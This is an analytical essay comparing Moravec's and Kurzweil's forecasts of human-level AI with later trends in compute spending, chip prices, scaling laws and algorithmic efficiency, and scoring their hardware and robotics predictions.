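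Villa's sums were too small, because doubling a budget buys only one doubling of computing power, and the supercomputers of 1998 were about five doublings short of what was needed. Moravec answered that the investment would have to be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people thought AI was useful or plausible enough to justify it. He compared AI with atomic physics before the Second World War, which governments had considered an oddity until the atomic bomb. In the 1960s governments had paid generously for machine translation and for computers to manage a nuclear war, but the gap in computing power was then too large to close by spending more.

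He also argued that computing power grows only linearly with money but exponentially with time. He preferred working patiently towards AI "around 2020" to campaigning for a crash programme that might bring it a few years sooner. His argument holds for a single increase in spending. A budget that grows a hundredfold and then stays there brings the date forward by 6.6 doubling times, but only once. A budget can also grow exponentially, in which case its growth rate adds to that of computation per dollar. Moravec allowed for something like this when he hoped that a mass market for robots would attract investment "dwarfing any government program".

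### Trading researchers for computers

Hanson had asked Moravec whether AI would arrive sooner if a few researchers had all the computers. Moravec answered with a small model in the commentary that Hanson opened. He assumed that a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with support. The workstation runs at 100 MIPS in year 1, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. Computing power is proportional to what a researcher spends on it, and its price halves every year.

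| Researchers | Computer budget for each, per year | Year of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 20 |
| 500 | $200,000 | 19 |
| 125 | $800,000 | 17 |
| 10 | $10 million | 14 |

Dismissing 99 percent of the researchers would bring the date forward by only six years, and only if the remaining ten made all the discoveries that a thousand would have made in twenty years. Moravec did not believe they could. He thought AI needed a lot of trial and error and many advances depended on luck, so more researchers had more chances of success. Even if the ten succeeded, the public would wait several more years, because few uses would justify spending $10 million a year on one machine.

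The model leaves the dismissed researchers' salaries unspent. That money could give each of the ten remaining researchers a computer worth nearly $20 million a year, which would save another year. Hanson pointed out a larger omission, which is that the model has no rule for how the number of successful experiments depends on researchers and computing power. Without one, nobody can say which row of the table is best. For example, if extra workers never got in one another's way, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then immediately hire millions of people.

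In every row, annual spending also stays the same. The thousand researchers and their workstations cost $200 million a year. If that budget had doubled each year, with all the extra money spent on computers, they would have had enough computing power in about year 10, without dismissing anyone.

### From shrinking budgets to growing ones

Moravec had good reason not to expect budgets to grow. In the 1960s an AI laboratory paid a few million dollars for a computer, and by 1990 a researcher paid $1,000 for one that was only somewhat faster, so shrinking budgets had offset nearly all the gains from cheaper computation.

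The direction has since reversed. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's estimates in 2023 dollars, shows that the record cost of a training run rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for converting computation into money:

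cost = total operations ÷ (peak operations per second × fraction of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. If the chips reach 35 percent of that speed and rent for $2 an hour each, the run takes about 400 million chip-hours and costs about $800 million.

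The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth of that going to the final training runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12 and 23 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A forecaster estimating the budget for the first human-level AI should therefore multiply the cost of the final training run by between four and ten.

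Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI that year, though part of this goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep.

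Lenders have also been willing to provide money before the profits arrive. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. Villa was right that people would pay for expensive machines, and they have paid hundreds of times more than he proposed.

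### The world's supply of AI computation

Epoch AI measures the world's AI computing power in H100-equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips sold. Most of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and they leave out some smaller manufacturers.

By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so together they could do about 4 × 10^22. That equals 400 million brains by Moravec's estimate, or 2 million by Kurzweil's. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 170,000 brains by Kurzweil's estimate. These are peak speeds, which programs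 seldom reach.

Growth in computing capacity slowed a little in 2026, but Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity had still grown 2.6-fold in a year.

### Cheaper computation or more money?

Dividing the growth in computation by the growth in spending gives the growth due to cheaper computation. The table shows the result for three of Epoch AI's series: the computation behind leading language models, the speed of leading AI supercomputers, and the computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter. The row for chip sales is the roughest because it uses the large cloud companies' investment as a proxy for spending on chips, and that investment also covers buildings and power.

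| Series | Growth per year | From more money | From cheaper computation | Share of doublings due to money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | 3.5 times | 1.4 times | 78% |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times | 1.9 times | 1.3 times | 69% |
| AI chips sold worldwide | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 58% |

The figures for cheaper computation closely match the measured price-performance of chips. The growth in training costs is less certain. Poleg's chart shows the record cost rising only about tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or roughly doubling each year. There are also few estimates for recent models whose developers keep the details secret. Even so, higher spending has contributed more than cheaper chips.

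To include growing budgets in the crossing date, a forecaster adds the two rates of doubling:

years needed = doublings needed ÷ (doublings per year from cheaper computation + doublings per year from more money)

Moravec's 17.6 doublings take about 30 years if computation per dollar doubles every 1.7 years and the budget stays fixed. If total computation instead grows fivefold a year, as it has for language models, the doublings take less than eight years. The budget would have to rise about ten-thousandfold in that time, from $1,000 to $10 million, which is a small sum for a large company.

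The same growth cannot last long when it starts from today's budgets. Epoch AI expected yearly investment in AI chips and data centres to approach a trillion dollars in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's output. At 70 percent growth a year, it would pass 10 percent in the early 2030s unless the economy itself grew much faster. The leading developers' computation can grow faster than the world total for a few years if they take a larger share of the world's chips. After that, Epoch AI calculates, quadrupling their computation every year would require total investment to more than double annually. A forecaster can therefore use the fivefold rate for a few years at most, and has to rely mainly on the slower gains in computation per dollar for longer periods.

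## Getting from sufficient hardware to human-level AI

Once the hardware is sufficient, someone still has to find a program that makes the computer intelligent, and trends in chips and prices don't show how long that will take. Moravec expected it to happen quickly, because he thought AI had been held back more by a lack of computing power than by a lack of ideas.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's evidence came from the computers that AI laboratories had used. Between 1960 and 1990 computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but Moravec found that the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In the late 1950s researchers had worked on some of the largest machines, such as the IBM 704, which ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. Then money became scarce and research groups multiplied, so laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.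 The PDP-10s of the 1970s, the VAX computers of the early 1980s and the Sun workstations that followed all ran at about 1 MIPS.

By 1990 even a low-end personal computer ran that fast, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. Their machines then reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and their programs improved over the same years. On 10-MIPS computers, hand-built programs could read most printed text. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

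Computer chess avoided the stall because computer makers lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. The ratings of chess programs rose from about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. That is 23 doublings, or about 80 rating points per doubling. Somewhat less than that came from speed, since Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and careful tuning.

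This contrast between chess and the rest of AI is the best part of Moravec's case, but it is only a correlation. The 1990s also brought cheap memory and large collections of recorded speech and text. Chess is also a favourable example because its rules define the problem completely, so a faster machine can use its extra speed immediately.

### McCarthy's test

McCarthy answered the first version of this argument in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. He thought existing computers would suffice if someone programmed them well enough, but granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

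McCarthy then used Moravec's own figures to argue against him. They implied that the laboratory's mainframe could do everything the visual cortex does to one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and a newer machine would need only nine hours. If computer vision lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it slowly on a single picture, but he could not because nobody knew which thousand operations to apply.

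So researchers in 1976 lacked the right operations as well as fast computers, but slow computers also made those operations harder to find. At 44 hours a picture, a researcher can run fewer than 200 trials a year, while a computer a thousand times faster allows nearly 200,000. Moravec similarly complained in 1998 that research careers were too short for the more elaborate vision experiments. On this view, hardware matters for discovering the program as well as for running it.

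### Fields limited by knowledge

Hanson objected in 1998 that Moravec had picked his examples from an unrepresentative group. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition because these fields seemed to need too much computing. They chose problems that seemed limited by the knowledge in a program, and they blamed slow progress on how much of it someone had to enter. If they were right, faster computers would not help much in their fields.

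Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to capture only the conscious surface of thought. Most intuition is unconscious, he wrote, and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether Moravec therefore accepted that acquiring those terabytes might not keep pace with hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, but he maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress under existing conditions. He expected a commercial robot industry to supply the missing experiments and data.

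In the same exchange, Duch called speed "just one necessary condition" and said the other was the proper structure. He listed problems that speed alone would not solve, including representing complex knowledge and building a store of common sense. He wrote that finding a suitable structure was fairly simple for chess, harder for the board game go, and harder still for everyday thinking.

Moravec argued that computing power matters by pointing out that a mouse cannot reach human intelligence even though its brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, but it does not show that scale is enough, because mice and people share a design that evolution had already found. Moravec thought engineers could find such a design by trial and error, since evolution had needed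 at most 10^18 "survival experiments". But each experiment was the life of an animal, and the number of trials does not account for the resources each one required.

### Copying the brain's design

Kurzweil agreed with the critics that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most promising way to develop the software was to copy the design of the brain. Researchers would first slice and scan frozen brains. From about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of living people and record every connection from close up. Engineers would work out what each region computes, write an efficient program that does the same, and combine the programs. He expected complete maps of the brain's neurons and connections to be possible in the 2020s. In an interview quoted by Econlib (2005), he also said it was conservative to expect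 effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves disputed this step in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that faster computers only run today's software faster, and that writing software as capable as a person first requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They said this understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They called the resulting slowdown the "complexity brake". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the routes to such software that the argument has to rule out: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch.

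Paul Allen had called the law of accelerating returns a mere assertion about the past. Kurzweil replied at length in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), comparing the law to thermodynamics, in which each particle moves unpredictably but the gas as a whole behaves regularly. The comparison is weak because a gas has an enormous number of particles, while a few companies and inventions account for much of the progress in computing.

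His answer on complexity was better. The brain's initial design has to fit in the genome, which holds tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. That is too little to specify the brain's 100 trillion or so connections one by one, so the brain must consist largely of repeated patterns, with most of the detail coming from experience. This limits how much design there is to discover but not how long discovering it takes, since a short set of instructions can produce behaviour that takes decades to understand.

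Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a brain without understanding it. Hanson noted in Overcoming Bias' *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* that Kurzweil therefore agreed with Allen that human-level software would come from understanding how the brain works. The two disagreed about how fast neuroscience would provide that understanding. Neuroscience has progressed more slowly than Kurzweil hoped, and by 2024 whole-brain models built from wiring maps had got as far as the fruit fly.

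Kurzweil had mentioned another route in 2001, which was to train large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read and understand documents on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's books and journals.

### Running a mind and creating one

An estimate of the brain's computing power gives the operations per second needed to run a human-level system. The computation needed to train one is measured as a total number of operations. The amounts needed for training and running can differ enormously. A neural network stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called parameters. A standard language model does about 2 operations per parameter for each word fragment it reads or writes, and about 6 for each fragment it trains on.

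Take a model with 100 billion parameters that handles ten fragments a second.

1. Running it takes 2 × 10^11 operations per fragment, or 2 × 10^12 a second. That is a fiftieth of Moravec's brain estimate.
2. A common rule is to train on 20 fragments per parameter, or 2 trillion in all.
3. Training then takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12, or 1.2 × 10^24 operations.
4. A computer just fast enough to run the model would need about 19,000 years to train it.

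Moravec imagined training robots on factory computers a thousand times as fast as his estimate of the human brain's speed. Each would do about 3 × 10^24 operations in a year. Grok 4's training run used about 160 times as many.

Biological estimates of the computation needed to create a mind depend on whether they include evolution. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second does about 10^24 in its first thirty years, which might be the amount needed to educate a person. But a newborn's brain already has a design, which evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. Adding up the activity of all the nervous systems in that history gives more than 10^40 operations.

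### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned these comparisons into a forecast in 2020. She weighted several estimates, which she called biological anchors, of the computation needed to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then compared the result with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the forecast gave a 10 percent chance of such AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

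Her middle anchors assumed a neural network about as large as the brain and varied the time horizon, which is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A network that runs at 10^15 operations a second and learns from 10^13 attempts would need 10^28 operations of training if each attempt lasts a second, and about 10^33 if each lasts a day. The choice of horizon affects the total far more than the difference between Moravec's and Kurzweil's brain estimates does.

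Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined conversation with Moravec and his successors. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of that knowledge. Moravec had a graph only for the first. By Yudkowsky's account, the computing power needed falls as knowledge grows, so the available computing power must eventually be enough, but nobody can say when.

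Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw the brain's 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and make up for it by working in huge numbers, while a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another. He was confident that a good enough designer could match a human mind with less computation than the brain uses.

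The energy comparison goes too far, because computation constrains what a program can do far more directly than electricity does, and performance on many tasks rises predictably with computation. The rest of the argument is harder to answer. Cotra had partly anticipated it by describing her estimate as the time when one expensive route would become affordable. If somebody found a cheaper route first, AI would come sooner, so the anchors could still serve as a rough upper limit on its arrival date. Yudkowsky replied that the limit holds only if the expensive route works. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

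By 2026 the compute-intensive route was working better than he had expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change of method since 2020 large enough to upset Cotra's framework, though progress sped up around 2024 when developers trained models to reason at length before answering. Her main error was underestimating the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. She and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take 22 years at the expected rate and 12 at the actual one.

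Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. She had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. In 2025, John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, and the predicted date moved to 2030. That is another forecast, so it cannot yet show that the method works. Cotra's error does support Yudkowsky's point that misjudging how fast knowledge improves can make a forecast wrong, however carefully the biology is estimated.

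### What deep learning showed

The systems that overtook the older approaches learned from data. Their developers did not copy brains, although neural networks loosely resemble nerve cells. In deep learning, a program gradually adjusts the parameters of a network with many layers until its outputs fit the examples.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, concluded from this history in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods of search and learning outperform programs built on researchers' own knowledge once enough computation is available. His examples were chess, go, speech and vision, where built-in knowledge had helped at first. Sutton gave the falling cost of computation as the underlying reason, which is close to Moravec's view. However, his essay relied on selected cases and did not measure how much a given increase in computation would improve performance.

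Kaplan and colleagues supplied one for language models in 2020. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts, they found a smooth relationship across six orders of magnitude between a model's error and its computation, data and size. In simplified form the relationship, called a scaling law, is

error = E + A × (training compute)^(−α)

Here the error measures how badly the model predicts the next word fragment, E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and A is a constant. Estimates of α range from about 0.09 to 0.15, so halving the removable part of the error takes about 90 to 1,700 times as much computation. Steady improvement therefore needs exponentially growing computation, which cheaper chips and larger budgets supplied. The law predicts a model's error, but not how low the error must be for the model to do a person's job.

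GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train, which allows a rough check on the 1976 argument. The PDP-10 would have needed about three billion years to perform that many. Moravec's computer, a million times faster than the PDP-10, would have needed about three thousand years, and McCarthy's, a billion times faster, about three years. McCarthy was right that the ideas of the time were inadequate, since the methods for training deep networks came later, but his hope that existing machines would be enough has found no support. Moravec was right that AI needed vastly more computing power, but a millionfold increase was too small to train a system like GPT-3 in a useful amount of time.

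Hanson and Duch were right that knowledge was a bottleneck. Researchers had tried to enter it by hand, but deep learning used computation to extract it from text. This worked partly because billions of people had put their writing on the internet for other reasons, a resource that charts of computing power don't include. In 2016, a program that combined deep networks with search beat a top professional at Go, which had been Duch's example of a harder structure. Moravec had told Sandberg that specialised ways of organising control and learning seemed much better for robots than neural networks, but these methods did less well.

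Allen and Kurzweil were both wrong that the software had to wait for an understanding of the brain. Developers built language models from scratch, and they still understand only part of how the models work. Kurzweil's other route, having machines read what people have written, came much closer, but he expected the machines to understand language first. Models instead learned to understand language by training on a large share of that writing. They also parallel his argument from the genome, since a few hundred lines of code can define a language model and nearly all of its detail comes from training.

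### How much came from algorithms

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured software progress in the same unit as hardware progress. They calculated how much computation later designs needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less, which means the computation required had halved every 16 months. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period.

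In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that language-model algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Over the same period, computation grew by seven orders of magnitude. Measured in doublings, about 60 percent of the progress came from more computation and 40 percent from better algorithms. The estimate comes from a statistical comparison of hundreds of published models, and Whitfill's later correction suggests it may be ten times too high.

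In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

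The rest of the gain appeared only at larger scale. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one fragment after another. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, compares all the fragments in a passage with one another at once. Its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times at a high error target to about 29 times at a lower one, which took more computation to reach. Gundlach and colleagues extended the two curves to the training runs of 2023 and got the following breakdown.

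| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row corrects Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice to use extra computation mostly for larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, so a hundred times the computation should go to a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. The correction saves little in small runs, but the savings grow with the size of the run.

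For a developer with a small budget, about 10^16 operations, the gain from all these algorithms may be only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that a doubling every two years gives in a decade. So some of the progress that forecasters credit to better algorithms depends on more computation. The measured rate of progress also depends on the older model used for comparison. One sequence of ever larger modern models appears to improve by 63 percent a year when compared with the LSTM, purely because the models are growing, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

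These are the best measurements available of where the gains came from, but the largest factor is extrapolated from test models with at most 29 million parameters. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve changes the result considerably. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate.

Data could account for part of that gap. Gundlach and colleagues did not test this, but they cite work in which most older collections of web text differed in training efficiency by at most a factor of three, with a claimed tenfold gain for one newer collection. They also cite a September 2026 essay by Patel and Han titled *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. No comparable experiment has yet measured how much of the recent gains came from data and how much from algorithms. By one estimate, training models to reason at length, which became common after 2023, improved them as much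 as about ten times more training computation would have, but it also made each answer require much more computation.

Another reason for caution with a single rate of algorithmic progress is that a rate measured on one task may not carry over to human-level AI. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, algorithms may reduce the compute needed for abilities AI already has faster than they add new ones. Astral Codex Ten argues the reverse, that gains are larger on hard tasks because researchers have already found the easy improvements for simple ones.

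### Putting software into the calculation

A forecaster can now add software to the date formula, with total training computation in place of speed:

years needed = log2(training compute required ÷ largest run so far) ÷ (doublings per year from computation + doublings per year from algorithms)

The table starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025 and uses the two illustrative requirements from the biological anchors. The faster rate is the recent growth in effective compute. The slower one assumes that budgets stop growing, computation per dollar rises 1.5-fold a year, and algorithms improve 2.1-fold a year, the average implied by the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues.

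| Training compute required | Doublings needed | Years at 10.7 times a year | Years at 3.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 (attempts of one second) | 4.3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10^33 (attempts of one day) | 20.9 | 6 | 13 |

The growth rates come from measurements, but nobody has measured how much computation human-level AI requires, and the table covers only two guesses. The slower growth rate may also be too high. If the largest gains from algorithms appear only as training runs grow, a halt in spending would slow algorithmic progress as well.

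## Checking the forecasts against what happened

A grader needs the forecaster's original words, because people who retell a forecast tend to drop its conditions and change its date. The grader also has to separate claims about hardware from claims about ability. Anyone can check a computer's speed and price, but deciding whether a robot is as capable as a lizard takes judgment, so the grade depends on who gives it. Kurzweil marked 86 percent of his own predictions for 2009 as correct, while volunteers who graded predictions from the same book marked about half that share as correct.

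### What Moravec predicted in 1988

Yudkowsky opened *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with an imaginary Moravec, who says he predicted in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that human-level AI would arrive in "2010 or thereabouts". If the real Moravec had predicted that, he would have been wrong by well over a decade.

Several readers objected in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the sentence that he thought Yudkowsky had misread. It gives Moravec's dates only for the hardware, before 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer, if computers kept improving at the same rate. Another reader pointed to a passage on "Human equivalence in 40 years" and took it to mean human-level machines by 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, skimmed the book and thought the forty years referred to the power of a personal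 computer. Moravec seemed to him to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years.

The book's first sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, supports the later date: "I believe that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years." Since the fifty-year forecast was already in the 1988 book, Moravec did not add it later to fix a failing argument. Yudkowsky had suggested in the comments that Moravec might have updated such an argument between 1988 and 1998.

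Moravec's predicted date for human-level ability then barely moved for a decade, as the table shows. Elon University keeps a record of his 1995 interview with *Wired*.

| Source | What Moravec expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | By 2038 |
| *The Universal Robot*, 1991 | Robots reason like humans | About 2041 |
| *Wired* interview, 1995 | People do no job better than robots | 2040 |
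| Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, 1999 | A freely moving machine has a person's intellectual abilities | 2040 |

Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 reissue of the last of these, still gives 2040 as the date. Nobody can make a final judgment on these forecasts yet.

Yudkowsky has a better case against Moravec's assumption that intelligence follows quickly once the hardware exists. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern defended Moravec in the comments, saying that Moravec never committed to how long this would take. But in the 1998 commentary that Hanson opened, Moravec gave a model in which researchers succeed in the same year their workstations reach 100 million MIPS. That is year 20 of the model, or about 2017 if year 1 is 1998.

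The hardware arrived on time. In 2017 Nvidia began selling the V100, which performed about 1.2 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second and cost roughly $10,000, well within the $100,000 a year budgeted in the model for each researcher's computer. Human-level AI did not arrive that year. Moravec had called his model simple, but he had used it to explicitly predict no delay between hardware and intelligence.

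### The hardware dates

The next table scores the hardware forecasts. "For $1,000" means dollars of the year in which each man wrote, corrected for inflation.

| Forecast | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 operations a second for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech built such a machine by 2004 | About six years early |
| Moravec, 1998: supercomputers exceed 10^14 by about 2008 | IBM's BlueGene/L did so in 2005 | About three years early |
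| Kurzweil, 2001: supercomputers reach 2 × 10^16 by 2010 | China's Tianhe-2 did so in 2013 | About three years late |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 for $1,000 by 2030 | Personal computers with a good graphics card did so by about 2017 | About thirteen years early |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 for $1,000 before 2030 | AI chips reached it by 2025 with 16-bit arithmetic | Correct at low precision |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 around 2023 | In 2025 AI chips were 33 times short at 4 bits and 200 times short at 16 | Missed |

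Moravec recorded the first of these successes himself. Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million (less than $4 million in 1988 dollars) and measured their combined speed at more than 10 trillion operations a second.

A personal computer budget of $1,000 in 1988 dollars is a little over $2,000 in 2017 dollars. In 2017, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card did 11 trillion 32-bit operations a second and cost $699, which left enough money for the rest of the machine. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) uses a newer card for the comparison, the RTX 4090, which does about 80 trillion 16-bit operations a second and sold for $2,000 to $4,000. At the lower price, it cost less than $1,000 in 1988 dollars.

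Moravec's hardware record is therefore good and Kurzweil's is poor, mostly because Kurzweil's target of 2 × 10^16 was 200 times higher. With Moravec's target of 10^14, Kurzweil could have claimed the same success with low-precision chips. At one doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 would not buy 2 × 10^16 4-bit operations until around 2034.

The comparison also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the 2025 AI chip still fell short of Moravec's 1998 target by a factor of about 28. Counting low-precision arithmetic is fair for running a neural network, but less fair for the hand-written robot programs Moravec had in mind, because some of them would need more exact numbers.

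His forecast was much less accurate for memory. The RTX 4090 has 24,000 megabytes, about 1/4,000 of the 100 million that Moravec thought necessary to match a brain. *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* points out that the forecast's accuracy depends on whether memory means disk storage or working memory. Hard disks come much closer to the target, but a program that had to fetch its data from them would run far too slowly to use the processor's speed.

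### Lizards, mice, monkeys and people

In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected robots to pass through four generations, each with about the brainpower of a particular kind of animal. The article dates only the first and last generations. The dates for the middle two come from his book *Robot*, published the same year.

| Brainpower | MIPS | What the robots can do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
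| Lizard | 5,000 | Almost any simple chore for which someone has written a program | 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | Learn on the job from signals of success and failure | 2020 |
| Monkey | 5 million | Learn quickly by rehearsing tasks in a simulated world | 2030 |
| Human | 100 million | Abstract and generalize | 2040 |

Moravec expected the lizard-like robots to be as big as people and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Nobody sold such a machine in 2010. In 1991 he had expected robots with the senses and movement of a reptile within that decade, so he had already pushed his near-term date back by about ten years without changing his date for human-level robots.

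Moravec's forecasts for single-purpose machines were more accurate. He described a robot vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, fit under furniture and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. In *Robot* he suggested that home robots might appear around 2005. iRobot's Roomba went on sale in 2002 but bounced around without a map. Mapping models followed around 2010, and self-emptying docks became common only after 2018. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an interview with Moravec, reports that he considers his current robot vacuum the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

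Industrial robots also made progress. Moravec wanted to sell a "navigation head" that would let forklifts and floor cleaners find their own way for six months without a serious mistake, and his company Seegrid later sold self-driving warehouse vehicles. Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses by 2025, but many of them move across floors that are marked with codes and closed to people. Those robots are closer to the guided vehicles of the 1990s than to a machine that can work in any house.

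Moravec expected greater computing power to lead to humanlike abilities. He wrote that if he was wrong, people would someday find skills that robots still lacked even when their computers matched the whole brain of an animal or person with those skills. On his scale, a lizard's brain is equivalent to 5,000 MIPS, which laptops reached before 2010, and a monkey's to 5 million, which a good graphics card now exceeds. Robots that do varied chores in an unfamiliar home are still not an ordinary product.

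The forecast failed here, but there are several possible explanations. Moravec's scale may underestimate the computing power needed. Good hands and touch sensors are expensive, and robots have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from. Moravec thought such a failure would reveal a fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack, but any of these problems could explain the delay without one.

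The generations also arrived out of order. Researchers now routinely train walking robots in simulation with rewards and penalties, which combines the methods Moravec assigned to the mouse and monkey generations, but no robot can yet do all the chores he assigned to the lizard generation. Computers can reason about abstract questions without first having a monkey's grasp of the physical world.

### The flood

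In his 1998 article, Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorization were in the lowlands, already under water. Theorem proving and chess were in the foothills. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the mountain peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century, or by about 2048.

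The picture is based on what people now call Moravec's paradox, that much of what is hard for people is easy for computers, and the reverse. Sight and movement improved over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so people see and move well without noticing how difficult it is. Mathematics is recent, and people are bad at it in absolute terms.

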